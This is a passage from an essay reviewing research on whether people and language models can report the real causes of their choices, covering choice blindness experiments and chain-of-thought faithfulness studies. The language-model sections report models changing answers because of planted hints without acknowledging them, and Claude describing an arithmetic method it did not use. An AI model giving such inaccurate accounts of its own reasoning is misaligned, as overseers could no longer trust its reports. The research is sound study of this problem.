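- **Colleges:** Peter Wright and Peter Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed in five respects. People reported how much each respect had mattered to them more accurately than their relatives could.
- **Moods:** Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's opinions about what affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed, and outsiders gave almost identical answers.

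One likely explanation is that the families compared the colleges in the five respects while ranking them, so they had a comparison to remember. The women didn't choose their moods by considering the weather, and to find its effect they would have had to spot a pattern across about sixty days.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves said that people will be accurate when an influence is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. For example, when an experimenter said "uh-huh" every time someone used a plural noun, people began to use more plural nouns, and if questioned thoroughly they could usually say why. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could also report, to some extent, how much weight they gave to different kinds of information, though Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these experts were only repeating what they had been taught. Kellogg, in *When Can We Introspect Accurately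 About Mental Processes?*, proposed instead that accuracy depends on whether a process is automatic or one to which people deliberately give their attention. People learning a new concept reported accurately when the task led them to test hypotheses on purpose, but inaccurately when they learned automatically.

The debate then stalled. In 1987, White complained that nobody could say how introspective access, "whatever that is", would show up in the accuracy of reports. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe White's 1988 tenth-anniversary review as a meticulous summary of inconclusive results. Johansson and colleagues used a different method, secretly swapping what people had chosen.

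### When the experimenter knows the cause

In all these studies, researchers had to use patterns in many responses to infer what influenced people. With a split-brain patient, they can know what caused a single action. When Joe drew a saw, the experimenter, Michael Gazzaniga, knew it was because the right half of Joe's brain had seen one. Surgery had cut the route by which this information could have reached the half that controls speech. Joe could say what his hand had drawn only by looking at the paper, like anyone else in the room. In the footage that Fiala and Nichols describe, Joe named the drawing correctly, said he had seen a hammer, and then answered "I dunno".

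The patient who got up to leave the room and said he wanted a drink had no better access to the cause of his action. His explanation depended on what he saw himself doing, not on why he did it, so he could have given the same one if something else shown to the right half of his brain had made him get up.

These cases prove that a person can sincerely explain an action without any access to its cause, but not that people with intact brains usually do so. The shoppers in the stocking study had no severed connections, and Nisbett and Wilson's critics dispute whether the influence of position on their choices could have affected their explanations.

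### A hundred homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments most like the tenant's decision. In two of its five studies, people chose between homes to rent, and in a third they chose between films. In the other two, outsiders tried to work out how people in the earlier studies had chosen. The five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions.

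Each person in the first three studies made 100 choices between two options, such as two homes or two films, which differed in nine features. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The homes were imaginary, but participants choosing between films saw real ones and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

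To find out how each person chose, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the fullest model, a home's value is a weighted sum of its features:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x says how the home scores on a feature, from 0 to 1. Each w, from −1 to 1, says how much the person cares about that feature and in which direction. The probability of choosing home A over home B is then

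P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value.

People often take shortcuts, so the researchers also allowed for three simpler strategies. People might go by a single feature, count every feature they care about equally, or consider only which home is better on each feature and ignore by how much. Some of these strategies can be combined, which gave six possible methods altogether.

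The choices can reveal which method someone uses. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 1.0. With her graded weights, A is worth 0.695 and B 0.575, so she will tend to choose A. If she counted the two features equally, A would be worth 1.0 and B 1.5, and she would tend to choose B. The researchers used differences like this over 100 choices to estimate both the method and the weights. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80%. Only 40% of the real participants used the fullest model, although earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did.

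After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each feature and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. They also counted how many people named the right method. If everyone had guessed, 17% would have been right.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
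|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Outsiders' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

So people knew a good deal about what had mattered to them but less about how they had combined it. The result for weights would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the experts correctly predicted that about 36% of people would name the right method.

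### Did they know more than an onlooker?

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that people reported their weights accurately because anyone could have guessed them. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of 421 outsiders with an earlier participant. The outsider saw all 100 of that participant's choices, pressed the same buttons, and answered the same questions about the participant. Outsiders, unlike the choosers, could earn a bonus for accuracy. This was a much harder comparison than the one in Nisbett and Bellows's study, where outsiders saw only brief descriptions.

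The choosers still did better than outsiders. Their reported weights were clearly more accurate, and they were 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the choosers were aware of some of the influences on their choices.

This doesn't quite show that they remembered how they had chosen. A man who has always hated small rooms could say that size mattered a lot to him without recalling any of the 100 choices. Two findings count against this explanation. Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that outsiders did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. The second finding is weak evidence, because two men of the same age and background can feel differently about small rooms. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled the explanation out. They asked people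 for their weights only after the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check in 1977, which was to ask beforehand. If those answers were just as accurate, there would be less reason to think that people had observed themselves choosing.

The researchers also varied the homes but not what people cared about. Their results show that people tended to report giving more weight to the features they had in fact weighted more heavily. To show that a person's report would have changed if her weights had changed, they would have needed to alter the weights and ask again. They propose doing this with subtle visual cues, which can shift how people weigh features in ways that are hard to guess.

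Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it. One of those traits was self-reported insight, so people who feel they understand their own decisions may be no better than others at reporting the causes.

### Price, light and the sixth flat

People seem to report the causes of a choice fairly well when those causes are features they attended to and weighed while choosing. They do much worse with influences that nobody would think of as a reason, such as where the stockings lay on the table or a word they had learned earlier. They also tend to credit things that seem influential, such as a noisy saw, whether or not those things made a difference. The homes experiment favoured accurate reports, because participants saw nine labelled features and were told to notice how they chose. Someone viewing a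 real flat might be swayed by a smell or a friendly agent without ever weighing it as a feature.

The tenant's report may therefore depend on her reason in some respects but not in others. If she had compared several flats and chosen hers for its light instead of its price, she would quite likely have said so. But if she had taken it because it was the sixth she had seen that day and she was tired of looking, she might well have said "the price" anyway. "I was tired" is a less flattering reason, and the order in which people see things is one of the influences that Nisbett and Wilson expect them to miss. Whether her actual belief is sensitive depends on whether the light or her tiredness would have decided her choice if the price hadn't.

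## Do people notice when they are told they chose something else?

Even if the tenant doesn't know why she took the flat, she surely knows which one she took. Most people would expect to know just as reliably what they chose a few seconds ago. Psychologists have tested this by secretly handing people the option they rejected and asking them why they chose it.

Let *p* be "I chose this one", said by someone about the picture they are holding. The experimenter makes *p* false, keeps nearly everything else the same, and checks whether the person still believes it. This is almost a direct test of Nozick's condition 3. But the experimenter learns what people believe only from what they say, and someone who notices a swap may not say so.

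### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, participants then had to explain their choice with the photograph in front of them. Three of these trials involved a trick:

1. Behind each picture, the experimenter hides a second card that shows the other face.
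2. The participant points to the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

The researchers left out two people who saw through a badly performed trick. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and gave some sign of noticing 46 of them (13%). Psychologists call noticing a swap concurrent detection and failing to notice one choice blindness. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Even those with unlimited time and dissimilar faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps.

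The experimenters then asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including these retrospective detections, the total was at most 26%. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found the two kinds very similar. Explanations given after a swap were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the others, and people were no more likely to laugh or to have no reason to give. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of the explanations.

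Some reasons fitted only the face the participant was holding, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen, as when someone holding a photo of a solemn woman praised her smile.

Johansson and colleagues say that, on a radical reading, these similarities cast suspicion on ordinary explanations too. But similar explanations can have different sources. A woman who chose a face for its smile and a woman looking for something nice to say about a face may both mention the smile. On an ordinary trial, the raters also couldn't tell whether a reason came from the original choice or from the card, because the card showed the face the participant had chosen.

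### Suspects, toys and politics

How many swaps people report depends on what they are choosing and on when the experimenter asks. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, gave 32 people in Singapore a computer version of the choice blindness task with faces. While typing their reasons, participants reported 17% of the swaps, and nobody disowned a face they had chosen. Accepting a face as their choice therefore had a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 83%, which made it only slight evidence that they had chosen it.

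Twelve of the 32 people reported a swap at the time, and twelve more described one when the researchers asked about any problems. The researchers then said that only one of two groups had seen swapped faces, although everyone had, and 26 people thought they had been in that group. Without a group that saw no swaps, we can't tell how many people would have said this without seeing one, and Taya and colleagues warn that some of the later claims may be guesses.

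In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) required people to say which faces had changed. The 119 participants watched films of minor crimes and tried to identify the culprits in line-ups. Two days later, they had to justify four decisions as if to a judge, but two of the four were not the ones they had made. They objected to 19% of the swaps at once and mentioned another 5.5% when asked whether anything had seemed strange. They identified a further 37% only after the researchers raised the possibility of swaps. A general warning that mistakes can happen made no significant difference. Average confidence fell from 69% to 44% after a swap, and from 71% to 66% when there was none.

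Children can be better than adults at noticing that their choice has been swapped. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) had children aged seven to ten choose between toys, then took the toy they hadn't chosen out of a box. The children objected to about half of the swaps immediately. Only about 10% of the adolescents, who chose between classroom chairs on a screen, objected at the time, though about 56% identified the swap afterwards. Telling the adolescents that their headmaster would act on their choices made no difference.

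The largest of these studies, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), used an online questionnaire posted shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. People marked how far they agreed with twelve statements. They then saw four of their answers, two of which the program had moved to the other side of the scale. They rated their confidence in each answer and could change it if they wanted to. People left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers as they were. They also changed about 7% of their unaltered answers, so some apparent corrections were probably changes of mind. They corrected about a quarter of the alterations to weakly held opinions and well over half of those to their strongest ones.

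Even people who corrected neither altered answer were often less confident in them. Of these people, 60% were less confident in both altered answers than in both real ones, compared with the one in six or so expected if the alterations had made no difference. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but there may be a simpler explanation. Someone who has forgotten her answer could reread the statement, disagree with the position on the screen, and feel less sure of it because of her present opinion rather than any memory of what she had answered.

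### Noticing a swap without reporting it

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people who say nothing have really missed the swap. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful photograph from each of thirty colour pairs. Eight times, the computer showed them the wrong photograph for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. An eye tracker measured their pupils. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to mark the pairs they thought had been swapped on a sheet showing all thirty. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces, as many earlier studies had.

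| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps picked out afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

With the photographs, people later picked out the swaps they hadn't reported almost as well as those they had. Only ten people reported the first swap, but 31 picked it out afterwards. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, yet they picked out 6.7 of the eight on average. Grassi and colleagues call noticing without reporting covert detection, and estimate that up to 33 of the 41 participants did it at least once.

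Nine of the ten who had reported nothing said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, with reactions like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing those pictures.

Thirty of the 41 people described the swaps before the researchers revealed them, when they had only been asked whether they had noticed anything special. This is hard to explain unless most of them had noticed during the experiment. But people could also have worked out the answers from the sheet. Someone who had noticed nothing might look at a pair, prefer the photograph on the left, remember talking about the one on the right, and infer a swap. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have affected the results.

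The results for faces are less clear. People picked out only 29% of the unreported swaps, but they also failed to pick out nearly half of the ones they had reported, so the memory test misses many swaps that people noticed. If silently noticed swaps were as easy to remember as reported ones, and people picked out unnoticed swaps only as often as unswapped pairs, then they had noticed roughly half of the swaps they didn't report.

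Pupils widen when something surprises us. In both experiments, they widened more for swapped pictures than for correct ones, whether or not the person reported the swap. This supports covert detection, but it doesn't prove that people were aware of the mismatch. With the faces, pupils widened even for swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. People may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their bodies may have reacted without their ever becoming aware of the swaps.

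### How much of choice blindness is silence?

A person who notices the swap but says nothing doesn't believe *p*, so she passes condition 3. If we count only the swaps people report, we wrongly class her as failing it. The 87% of swaps that people didn't report in the card trick is therefore an upper limit on how often they believed they had chosen a face they hadn't.

The true figure for the card trick may not be much lower, though. Johansson and colleagues also began their interviews by asking whether anything had seemed odd, and with that question alone they would have recorded only one retrospective detection. When participants learned about the trick, many were surprised and some didn't believe it. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people may not want to accuse an experimenter sitting opposite them. That could explain why they kept quiet during the task, but it explains less well why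 they still denied noticing after the experimenter had revealed the trick.

Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if they were looking for them. But Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, found that people told to watch for false feedback still accepted some options they hadn't chosen. They had no reason to hide what they noticed. Sauerland and colleagues found no link in adolescents between missing a swap and wanting to make a good impression. So some choice blindness is real, but how much depends on the experiment.

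Some people neither notice the false feedback nor fully believe it. A man who thinks he pressed the wrong key has a false belief about what his finger did, but he knows which picture he wanted. He would accept "I selected this one" and reject "I preferred this one", so whether he passes the test depends on what we mean by "chose". The opposite mistake also happens. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected a face they *had* wanted when they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. People's beliefs about what they chose therefore depend on what they think they did as well as on what they liked.

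### Did they know why?

Covert detection also means that fewer of the explanations count as confabulations. Eight of the ten people who reported nothing about the photographs said afterwards that they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They knew that they hadn't chosen it, so their explanations weren't sincere. They were closer to Bortolotti's Swati, who offers a good reason for a purchase without claiming that it was why she bought the item. This makes it harder to use such experiments to show, as Scaife wanted to, that people can't tell when they are confabulating.

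People who accept the swap are often confabulating. The woman who chose a blonde but says she chose her for her dark hair can't be reporting her real reason. The card trick improves on Nisbett and Wilson's experiments by showing which individuals are wrong, whereas those experiments mostly showed only that a group was. But the trick changes what the woman believes she chose, not why she chose it, so it doesn't directly test whether she knows her reasons. A person could describe her reasons correctly when holding the right card and still make something up when given the wrong one.

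People sometimes seem to give their real reasons even after their choice has been swapped. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people compare pairs of AI-written answers, a task that companies use to train language models. On the next page, Wu replaced some of their choices with the answer they had rejected. Participants reported only 9% of 200 swaps, but some who reported nothing gave reasons that came from the answer they had really chosen. They may have remembered their reason without noticing the swap, or noticed it and explained their original choice anyway.

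People can also keep their original preference after explaining a choice they didn't make. Taya and colleagues had people rate every face after making their choices. Explaining a swapped face narrowed the gap between the ratings of the two faces, but on average people still rated the face they had originally chosen as more attractive. About two weeks later, the swap no longer had a measurable effect.

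In Vogel (2024), *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, brain scans of people explaining choices they hadn't made showed activity in a network we also use to understand others. Vogel takes this to support the view that we know ourselves by interpretation. But we would expect this activity when people explain a choice they didn't make, because they have no real reason for it to remember. We would need evidence that people produce ordinary explanations in the same way, without also drawing on a memory of how they chose, to extend the conclusion to those.

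### Is trusting the card the same method as remembering?

Suppose there is no swap, and a woman correctly believes that she chose the face on the card in her hand. She may believe it because she remembers the face, or because the experimenter has just handed her the card as her choice. If these are different methods and she relies only on her memory, we learn little about her from people who trusted the card. If she relies only on the card, her belief is insensitive, because she would have accepted the other face on the same basis.

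Vogel, Johansson and colleagues suggest that people weigh the two, and that choice blindness occurs when someone's trust in what the experimenter shows them overrides signs that it doesn't match their choice. Nozick's rule for people who use several methods fits this account well. By that rule, the woman knows that she chose this face only if she would follow her memory when it conflicted with the card. A swap creates that conflict, and in the card trick most people seem to have followed the card. If she would have done so too, she doesn't know which face she chose, even though she is holding the right one.

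Wu's experiment with language models shows how much noticing a false claim about one's choice depends on having a record to check. Fifteen models, all older than today's best, chose between two answers and gave their reasons. The next message calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models' choices and reasons were still in the conversation, so anyone reading it could have corrected the mistake. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, while six models still rejected nearly all the false claims. Even their success doesn't show privileged access, because they could still read their choice in the conversation.

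People's memory of a choice can change. In a study by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, participants who took a memory test after making their choices often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Remembering would then give the same wrong answer as trusting the card, so treating the two as separate methods would no longer help.

Assuming that we've been given what we chose usually works better outside the laboratory. If a restaurant served you the wrong dish, it would probably be because of a mix-up in the kitchen, and you would probably notice. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps. A participant in the card trick is more like Henry among the barn façades, because someone nearby is producing convincing fakes.

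The tenant would notice at once if her flat were swapped for another, since she lives in it. It would be much easier to mislead her about why she chose it. A friend could say, "You took it for the price, you told me so in March", and the tenant might trust her friend over a faint memory of the light in the kitchen.

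## Can language models report their own reasons, preferences and abilities?

Researchers can't rerun the tenant's choice, but they can ask a language model the same question twice, with and without some influence in the prompt (the text it responds to). If the answer changes, they have good evidence that the influence mattered in that case. Nisbett and Wilson could usually show such an effect only for groups. Researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the influence.

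### A professor thinks the answer is B

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues cast doubt on whether this reasoning shows how a model actually reached its answer. In their experiment, which Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

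Young ran a much larger test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, count it as influenced.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably because the new hints were more explicit and Young used a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging them. The provider may also have updated the model. So the higher figures don't show that models have become more open about what influences them.

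The results also depend on how the reasoning is checked. For Young's main figures, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
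|---|---|---|
| You chose B in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists B as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects B | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key, and it says B | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably arises because a phrase search counts reasoning as an acknowledgement when it mentions the professor's opinion, even if it doesn't appear to rely on it.

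These percentages are hit rates for the report "the hint influenced me". We also need the false-alarm rate to judge how informative such a report is, but Young checked only the cases in which the model had switched. A model that reported that every hint influenced it would score 100%, even though most of the hints in this experiment didn't produce a switch. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) allowed for false positives and still found that reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, name an influence more often than other models do.

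Misleading hints may not be typical, either. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, tests that use only misleading hints overestimate how often models mention what influenced them.

### Left out of the answer

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its answer may still have noticed it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for mentions of the hint. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer didn't, and in another 11.8% neither did. So when the answer left out the hint, the reasoning had mentioned it about four times out of five. These models resemble the people who noticed that the experimenter had swapped their photograph and explained the choice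 anyway. But a keyword search can't show whether the reasoning acknowledged that the hint had influenced the answer.

The cases where neither part mentions the hint look most like confabulation, but some of them may be more like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who was right about her reason. A professor's opinion might lead the model to give more weight to the argument for B, and the model might then choose B because of that argument. Its explanation would leave out the professor's influence, but it wouldn't give the wrong reason.

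Developers can also train models to explain themselves better. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a cue, then has the model's reasoning rewritten to fit the result. The new version states that the cue changed the answer, that it made no difference, or that it pushed the model the other way. A model trained on all three kinds of cases can't do well by always saying that the cue changed its answer. But it could still learn which cues usually sway it and report those without detecting what happened in the particular case.

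*CRoS* (2026) gives examples from another training method. In one, the model works out the correct answer, writes that data in the prompt suggests a different one, and then switches to that wrong answer. Its explanation accurately describes the influence, even though the influence made its answer worse.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with the calculation inside it. It traces how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Claude uses at least two paths at once. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other works out its exact last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

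Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. If so, Claude would presumably describe carrying the 1 whatever method it used, like the tenant with her stock answer. The researchers didn't test this by changing the method. Claude may also have taken the question as a request for a good way to do the sum, much as Swati took "why?" as a request to justify her choice.

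Claude's written working sometimes matches what happens inside it. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, among its activations. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one. In the addition case, the researchers found the method Claude used, and it wasn't the one Claude described.

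### Macbeth's taste in flats

Fine-tuning can give a model a lasting preference, unlike a hint, which affects one answer. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues asked whether models could report something more exact.

They invented 100 decision-makers, including a Macbeth who chooses between flats and a Thor who chooses between refrigerators. For each decision-maker, they drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of the options' five features. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher weighted sum, much as in the homes experiment by Morris and colleagues. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height, 30 for natural light and 0 for everything else. A bright flat with high ceilings that scores 0.9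 for height and 0.8 for light has a weighted sum of −48. A gloomy flat that scores 0.2 for height and 0.3 for light has a weighted sum of −7, so he chooses the gloomy one.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training text never included the characters' weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate how heavily the models weighed each feature. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The models' answers correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

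The characters' weights were random, so a model could not do well just by knowing what most people like. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and nothing in Shakespeare or the property pages indicates which. If the characters had had ordinary tastes, general knowledge could have been enough, as it was for the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study who correctly guessed what makes an applicant seem intelligent.

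The training might not have completely replaced the models' old preferences, and the models could have used common sense to guess whatever was left of them. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't seen Macbeth's choices. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't work out their preferences by rereading their choices, because each conversation started afresh.

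Unlike Morris and colleagues, these researchers set the preferences themselves. If they had drawn different weights for Macbeth, the models' reports about him would generally have been different.

Training on correct reports about some of the characters made the models better at reporting on the others, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is harder to interpret, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports, and the models may partly have learned to use the rating scale better.

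### Do choosing and reporting share machinery?

The Macbeth reports could still be like those of the man who infers that he is tense from how much coffee he has drunk. Fine-tuning might have had two separate effects, making the model choose low ceilings and making it say that it prefers them. Its reports would then vary with its preferences without being caused by them. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible and don't claim that their models introspect.

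In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose workings they could examine. They trained it only on choices, never on reports, and compared two stages of training.

| Correlation between | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
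| The model's reports and the weights behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose much as Macbeth would, but its reports of what he wanted were poor. By 3,000 steps, its choices had improved slightly and its reports had become accurate.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the training a few layers at a time. The results suggested that the model now stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They tested this idea on a smaller, 40-layer model, which had never learned to report accurately when they trained every layer. Its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. They hypothesize that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for the layers that produce the words to use it.

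The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same examples, but one started from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. Both chose well, but only the one that started from the 3,000-step version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared these two patterns on a scale where 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The models that reported accurately averaged 0.34, and the others averaged 0.08.

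A more direct test switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task came back. The models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same amount.

This counts against the coffee explanation. If the training had taught choosing and reporting separately, the parts responsible for one should have little effect on the other. In the accurate models, the stored preference that drives the choices also seems to drive the reports, so the reports are grounded. But the two groups' scores overlap, so this method can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like the patient who always says he had porridge and is always right. They also can't explain why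 two smaller models ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of their choices.

Even a grounded report of this kind is a limited sort of self-knowledge. The models were answering on behalf of Macbeth, so we might say that they had learned about a fictional character, though a defender could reply that this Macbeth has no tastes apart from the ones the model acts on. The question was also about how the model had weighed the features while deciding, but the model had been told not to state a decision, and the conversation contained no earlier choice. It is therefore safer to read the answer as a report of what would influence the model's choices than of what had influenced one. Similarly, a tenant may know that she generally goes by price without knowing why she took this flat.

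### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models could each predict their own behaviour better than a different model trained on examples of it. When the researchers changed how a model behaved, its predictions changed to match, as we would expect if the predictions were sensitive.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could predict its own replies by simulating itself. If we ask a model whether its reply to some question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the reply internally and check the first letter, much as Lawlor's Katherine imagines holding a newborn to find out whether she wants another child. This is a way of knowing what one would do, and other models may be unable to use it, but it doesn't tell the model *why* it would reply that way.

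Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in what models know about grammar. A model's word probabilities show whether it treats "the keys are here" as more likely than "the keys is here", and we can also ask it directly which sentence is grammatical. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 21 open models did well by both measures, but there was no evidence that their answers reflected privileged access to their own probabilities. Similar models have similar probabilities, and this largely explained why a model's answers matched its own probabilities.

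Similarity between models can also hide the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the activations that the question produced either in that model or in a different one. At first, a model's own activations seemed to predict its success little or no better than the other model's did. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions, so a classifier could predict one model's success fairly well from signs that the other would succeed.

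Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none in mathematics. One likely reason is that a maths problem's apparent difficulty is much the same for every model, whereas whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on its own training.

So models have some information about their own knowledge that other models lack. However, Ashuach and colleagues used a classifier to read it from the activations and didn't ask the models anything. A model can contain information that doesn't affect its self-reports, as Atkinson and colleagues' model did after 1,000 steps.

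Models can be wrong even about which model they are. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a March 2026 survey of 102 models, 36 of which named a different model at least once when asked about themselves. DeepSeek V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and as DeepSeek in reply to another. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models can generally identify their own family but fail to recognise text they have written. They tend to attribute text to GPT or Claude, apparently because they associate those names with good writing. An outsider who knows which company's model they queried will do better. Even a model that gets its name right most likely learned it in training or read it in its instructions.

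### Does reading your own sentence count as introspection?

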